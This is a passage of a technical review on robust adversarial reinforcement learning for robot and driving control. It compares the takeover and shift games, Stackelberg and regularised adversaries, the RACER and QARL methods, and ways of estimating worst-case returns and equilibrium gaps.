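Tessler and colleagues trained deterministic networks for the takeover game, where the adversary sometimes replaces the protagonist's action, and the shift game, where the adversary always mixes its own action with the protagonist's. They tuned both methods on the hopper, varying α from 0.01 to 0.2, the number of protagonist steps per adversary step, and the exploration noise. For each setting, they trained five seeds and ran each final policy for 100 episodes without an adversary, using body masses that were not used in training.

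The takeover method was steadier than the shift method. Its returns peaked for α between 0.1 and 0.15 and fell on either side, whereas slight changes in the settings could radically change the shift method's results. One might expect such sensitivity if the shift game had no equilibrium in deterministic policies, but the experiment does not show that the hopper's game lacks one. The difference could also arise because the takeover adversary disturbs the robot occasionally, while the shift adversary does so at every step.

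With the settings chosen on the hopper, both methods beat ordinary training on most other robots, often even when nothing disturbed the robot. To find out why, Tessler and colleagues collected training data without the adversary's interference but still trained for the worst case. The shift method kept most of its advantage, but the takeover method also needed the interference, so part of its benefit may come from the more varied experience the adversary provides.

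The takeover method did worse than ordinary training on the inverted pendulum. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the hopper's settings may not suit this task, or that the adversary was too strong for a robot that has to keep a pole balanced. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, found a similar failure with 20 seeds and α = 0.1. On an undisturbed pendulum, the average cost was 4.24 for the takeover method and 8.17 for the shift method, against 0.61 for ordinary training. The failure is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but this repetition cannot distinguish between the two explanations because it used the same α.

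### Which player should update more often?

Tessler and colleagues usually gave the protagonist several training steps for each adversary step. They associate this schedule with the min-max problem, in which the protagonist replies to a committed adversary. Giving the adversary more steps corresponds to the max-min problem. The two values are equal in the takeover game, so they expected the order to matter only in the shift game. In practice, a stronger adversary hurt performance in the takeover game as well.

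They offer two explanations. One is that the total number of steps was fixed, so the protagonist received fewer of them. The other is that an adversary that converges quickly may drive the protagonist into a poor solution sooner. Repeating the test with the same number of protagonist steps in each run would help separate the two. The second explanation is plausible, since in the one-number shift game a fast adversary held the protagonist at a guaranteed return of 0, while a slower one let it reach 0.64. The result does not contradict the theorem, which applies to players who solve their problems completely.

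Huang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training*, observed a more extreme case. The protagonist controlled a simulated car that had to merge onto a highway, while the adversary controlled how aggressively another car drove. With three adversary steps per protagonist step, the adversary learned within about 20 iterations to block the lane before the merging car could enter. The protagonist's reward dropped to its lowest possible value and stayed there.

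The problem here may be a flat objective rather than a missing equilibrium. If blocking defeats every policy, any policy paired with blocking is a pure equilibrium, because neither player can do better by switching. Every policy also has the same worst-case return, so Φ is constant and gives the protagonist no gradient to follow.

### Adversaries that leave the task solvable

Huang and colleagues avoid this by changing what the adversary wants. It maximises

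−kJ + (1 − k)V*,

where V* is the best return that any policy could get in the environment the adversary has created, and k is between 0 and 1. They estimate V* by training another agent in that environment. Suppose blocking the lane gives J = V* = 0, while leaving a narrow gap gives J = 2 and V* = 10. With k = 1, the usual zero-sum adversary, blocking scores 0 and the gap scores −2, so the adversary blocks. With k = ½, the gap scores 4 and the adversary leaves it open. The protagonist follows the corrected Stackelberg gradient described earlier.

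The experiments used five training seeds and tested each policy over 48 episodes. In the highway task, k = ½ gave a higher and less variable reward than zero-sum training or training without an adversary, across a range of aggressiveness levels. In a lunar-landing task, where the adversary delayed the protagonist's commands by up to ten steps, the method beat its baselines most clearly at fixed delays of zero to three steps. The protagonist did well with k at 0.4 or 0.5, but was too cautious at 0.6 and 1 and fragile at 0. With k fixed at ½, the corrected gradient gave steadier results than ordinary gradient steps. The new objective and the new update rule both seem to help, but the new objective is no longer the max-min problem.

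Lee and Lee keep the game zero-sum but change its objective to the total cost divided by the total squared force. A larger force helps the adversary only if the cost grows by a larger percentage than the squared force. Doubling the force, for example, helps only if the cost more than quadruples. With this exact ratio, an adversary could score highly by hardly pushing at all, because the pole's starting tilt produces some cost even without a force. The implementation avoids this by adding 1 to the denominators in the gradient, so the adversary roughly maximises (1 + cost)/(1 + squared force).

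They compared their method with six others on two pendulum tasks. On the double pendulum, whose two links make it much harder to balance, their method had the lowest average cost at every constant test force. At a force of 4, its cost was 2.63 and the pendulum fell in 8% of episodes. The best alternative, Pinto and colleagues' method, had a cost of 5.13, and the pendulum fell in more than half of the episodes with every main baseline. The new method's lead nearly disappeared at a force of 6, beyond the training limit of 5. On the single pendulum, it was not the best in any of the main comparisons.

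A baseline trained under random forces, without an adversary, also did well on the double pendulum. Its cost, averaged over nine combinations of link masses, was 1.28, compared with 0.89 for the new method, but this difference could be due to chance. The learned adversary did clearly help against constant forces. Lee and Lee acknowledge that they did not search for the worst case in either test.

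A third approach weakens the adversary when the robot is already in a risky state. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* presents a method called RACER, which deducts reward from the adversary when, for example, the robot's torso is too low. On a walking task, this produced higher returns than ignoring the risk, while stronger attacks in risky states destabilised training. Like many methods, RACER trains two networks to estimate the return and uses the lower estimate as the training target. It also adds a penalty for differences between the estimates, because an adversary that drives them apart could otherwise make the protagonist too pessimistic.

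### Starting with a less rational adversary

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (Reddi, Tölle and colleagues, 2023) introduces QARL, a method that gradually makes the adversary less random. QARL first gives the adversary such a large entropy bonus that it acts almost at random, which makes the early game easier. It then shrinks the bonus while the protagonist's return stays above a threshold. If the bonus shrinks too slowly, the adversary is still partly random when training ends, and if it shrinks too quickly, the protagonist cannot adapt.

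The experiments covered 15 simulated control tasks with ten seeds each. The table shows average changes relative to soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm trained without an adversary. "Performance" appears to mean the return against a new adversary trained on the frozen protagonist. "Robustness" is the return without an adversary when properties such as mass and friction change.

| Method | Performance | Robustness |
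|---|---|---|
| QARL | +4.2% | +48.7% |
| Pinto and colleagues' method | −5.7% | +10.1% |
| Automatic curriculum on the adversary's force | −14.7% | −3.3% |
| MixedNE-LD | −16.6% | +20.0% |
| Hand-made curriculum on the adversary's strength | −18.0% | +11.7% |

The two curricula that gradually strengthen the adversary also start easy, so an easy start alone does not explain QARL's lead. In a separate maze task, a four-legged robot trained with QARL learned to anchor itself against the wind with one leg and could withstand winds four times as strong as those in training.

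The two columns rank the other methods differently. MixedNE-LD is second in robustness but fourth in performance, and the reverse is true of Pinto and colleagues' method, so good returns under changed physics do not reliably indicate good returns against an adversary. But the comparison is somewhat uneven, because MixedNE-LD and the hand-made curriculum trained against adversaries that act through the robot's own motors, while the others trained against outside forces.

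### What a new adversary can measure

Training a new adversary against a frozen policy θ is the most direct of these tests of the worst-case return Φ(θ). It gives only an upper bound on Φ(θ), because the protagonist's return against the trained adversary is at least as high as against the worst one.

The bound can be loose even in a simple game, such as J = −(θ − ω)² with both choices between 0 and 1. If the protagonist is frozen at θ = 0.6, a new adversary that starts at ω = 0.8 follows its gradient to ω = 1, where the return is −0.16. The true worst case is ω = 0, where the return is −0.36. Training several adversaries from different starts and keeping the lowest return would tighten the bound, but could not rule out a worse attack.

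This also makes it risky to compare policies. If one policy is harder for the adversary to learn against, its bound will be looser, and it may look more robust than a policy with a better worst case. *Keep on Going* (2025), a paper on training humanoid robots, describes a related training problem called the "weak adversary dilemma", in which a zero-sum attacker may not keep improving and the protagonist may then overfit to weak attacks.

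The RACER paper applies the new-adversary test to four tasks with five seeds. The table gives average returns. SAC's returns were measured without an adversary, so they are not comparable with the others as a test of robustness.

| Task | SAC, no adversary | Pinto and colleagues' method | QARL | RACER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, running | 261 | 258 | 254 | 300 |
| Hopper, standing | 119 | 153 | 145 | 190 |
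| Cheetah, running | 275 | 268 | 293 | 310 |
| Cart-pole, balancing | 498.5 | 497.8 | 498.3 | 498.5 |

RACER has the highest average in every task, but its results vary widely across seeds. On the hopper, its standard deviation is 191, about as large as its average. Its lead over the best rival trained with an adversary never exceeds 1.4 standard errors, so five seeds are too few to establish the lead in any one task.

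The cart-pole result is weak evidence of robustness, because the returns are close to the maximum of 500 with or without an adversary. But when the physics changes, RACER's average return on this task falls to about 301. In the other three tasks, its returns are also lower under changed physics than against the new adversary. The adversary may be too weak, since the experiment limits its force, and a worst case over small forces does not cover large changes in mass or friction.

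### Generated traffic

*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) uses other vehicles as the adversary. A generator produces several possible paths for another car in a recorded traffic scene, and a quick geometric calculation estimates the driving policy's return against each. Training then shifts the generator toward the more harmful paths, with a penalty for straying too far from ordinary traffic.

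The paper averages its results over six learning algorithms with five seeds each. Across five kinds of test traffic, policies trained this way crashed in 24% of episodes, compared with 28% for an earlier scenario generator and 32% for training on recorded traffic alone. In dangerous or rare scenes selected from real driving logs, where other cars reacted to the policy, the near-miss rates were 63%, 83% and 90% respectively. Always choosing the most harmful path during training produced worse policies than choosing with some randomness, which is consistent with the problems that overly strong adversaries cause for robots.

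The paper also measures how much a weaker search for attacks can overstate a policy's return. The policy's average return was 29.9 when the quick calculation was used to choose the attack, and 27.6 when full simulations were used to choose among the candidate paths. The first figure is about 8% higher, and even the better search considered only paths that the generator had proposed.

Another test plays two versions of each player against each other. The generator learns preferences during training in one version and stays fixed in the other. The entries are the driving policy's returns.

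| | Fixed generator | Learning generator |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy trained with a fixed generator** | 41.0 | 39.0 |
| **Policy trained with a learning generator** | 44.6 | 43.5 |

The bottom-right pair is a pure equilibrium of this small table, because the policy and the adversary would each do worse by switching to their other version. But this does not show that the trained networks are an equilibrium of the driving game, where each player could choose any other network.

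### Measuring the distance from equilibrium

A direct measure of the distance from equilibrium is the sum of what the two players could gain by deviating:

gap(θ, ω) = max_θ′ J(θ′, ω) − min_ω′ J(θ, ω′).

The gap is zero exactly when (θ, ω) is a pure equilibrium. At the shift game's local equilibrium (1, −1), the gap is 1 − 0.64 = 0.36. The smallest gap for any pair in that game is 0.17, the difference between the min-max and max-min values. In any game where these two values differ, the gap is at least their difference.

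To estimate the gap for neural networks, researchers would need to train a new adversary against the frozen protagonist and a new protagonist against the frozen adversary. Pinto and colleagues, Reddi and colleagues and the RACER paper report only the first of these tests. Apart from sampling error, the two tests together would give a lower bound on the gap, because a newly trained protagonist earns at most the true maximum and a newly trained adversary leaves the frozen protagonist with at least the true minimum. A large estimate would therefore show that the pair is not an equilibrium, but a small one could mean that the new players trained badly.

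A good policy can also have a large gap. In J = −(θ − ω)², θ = ½ is the most robust single choice, but the Stackelberg solution (½, 1) has a gap of ¼.
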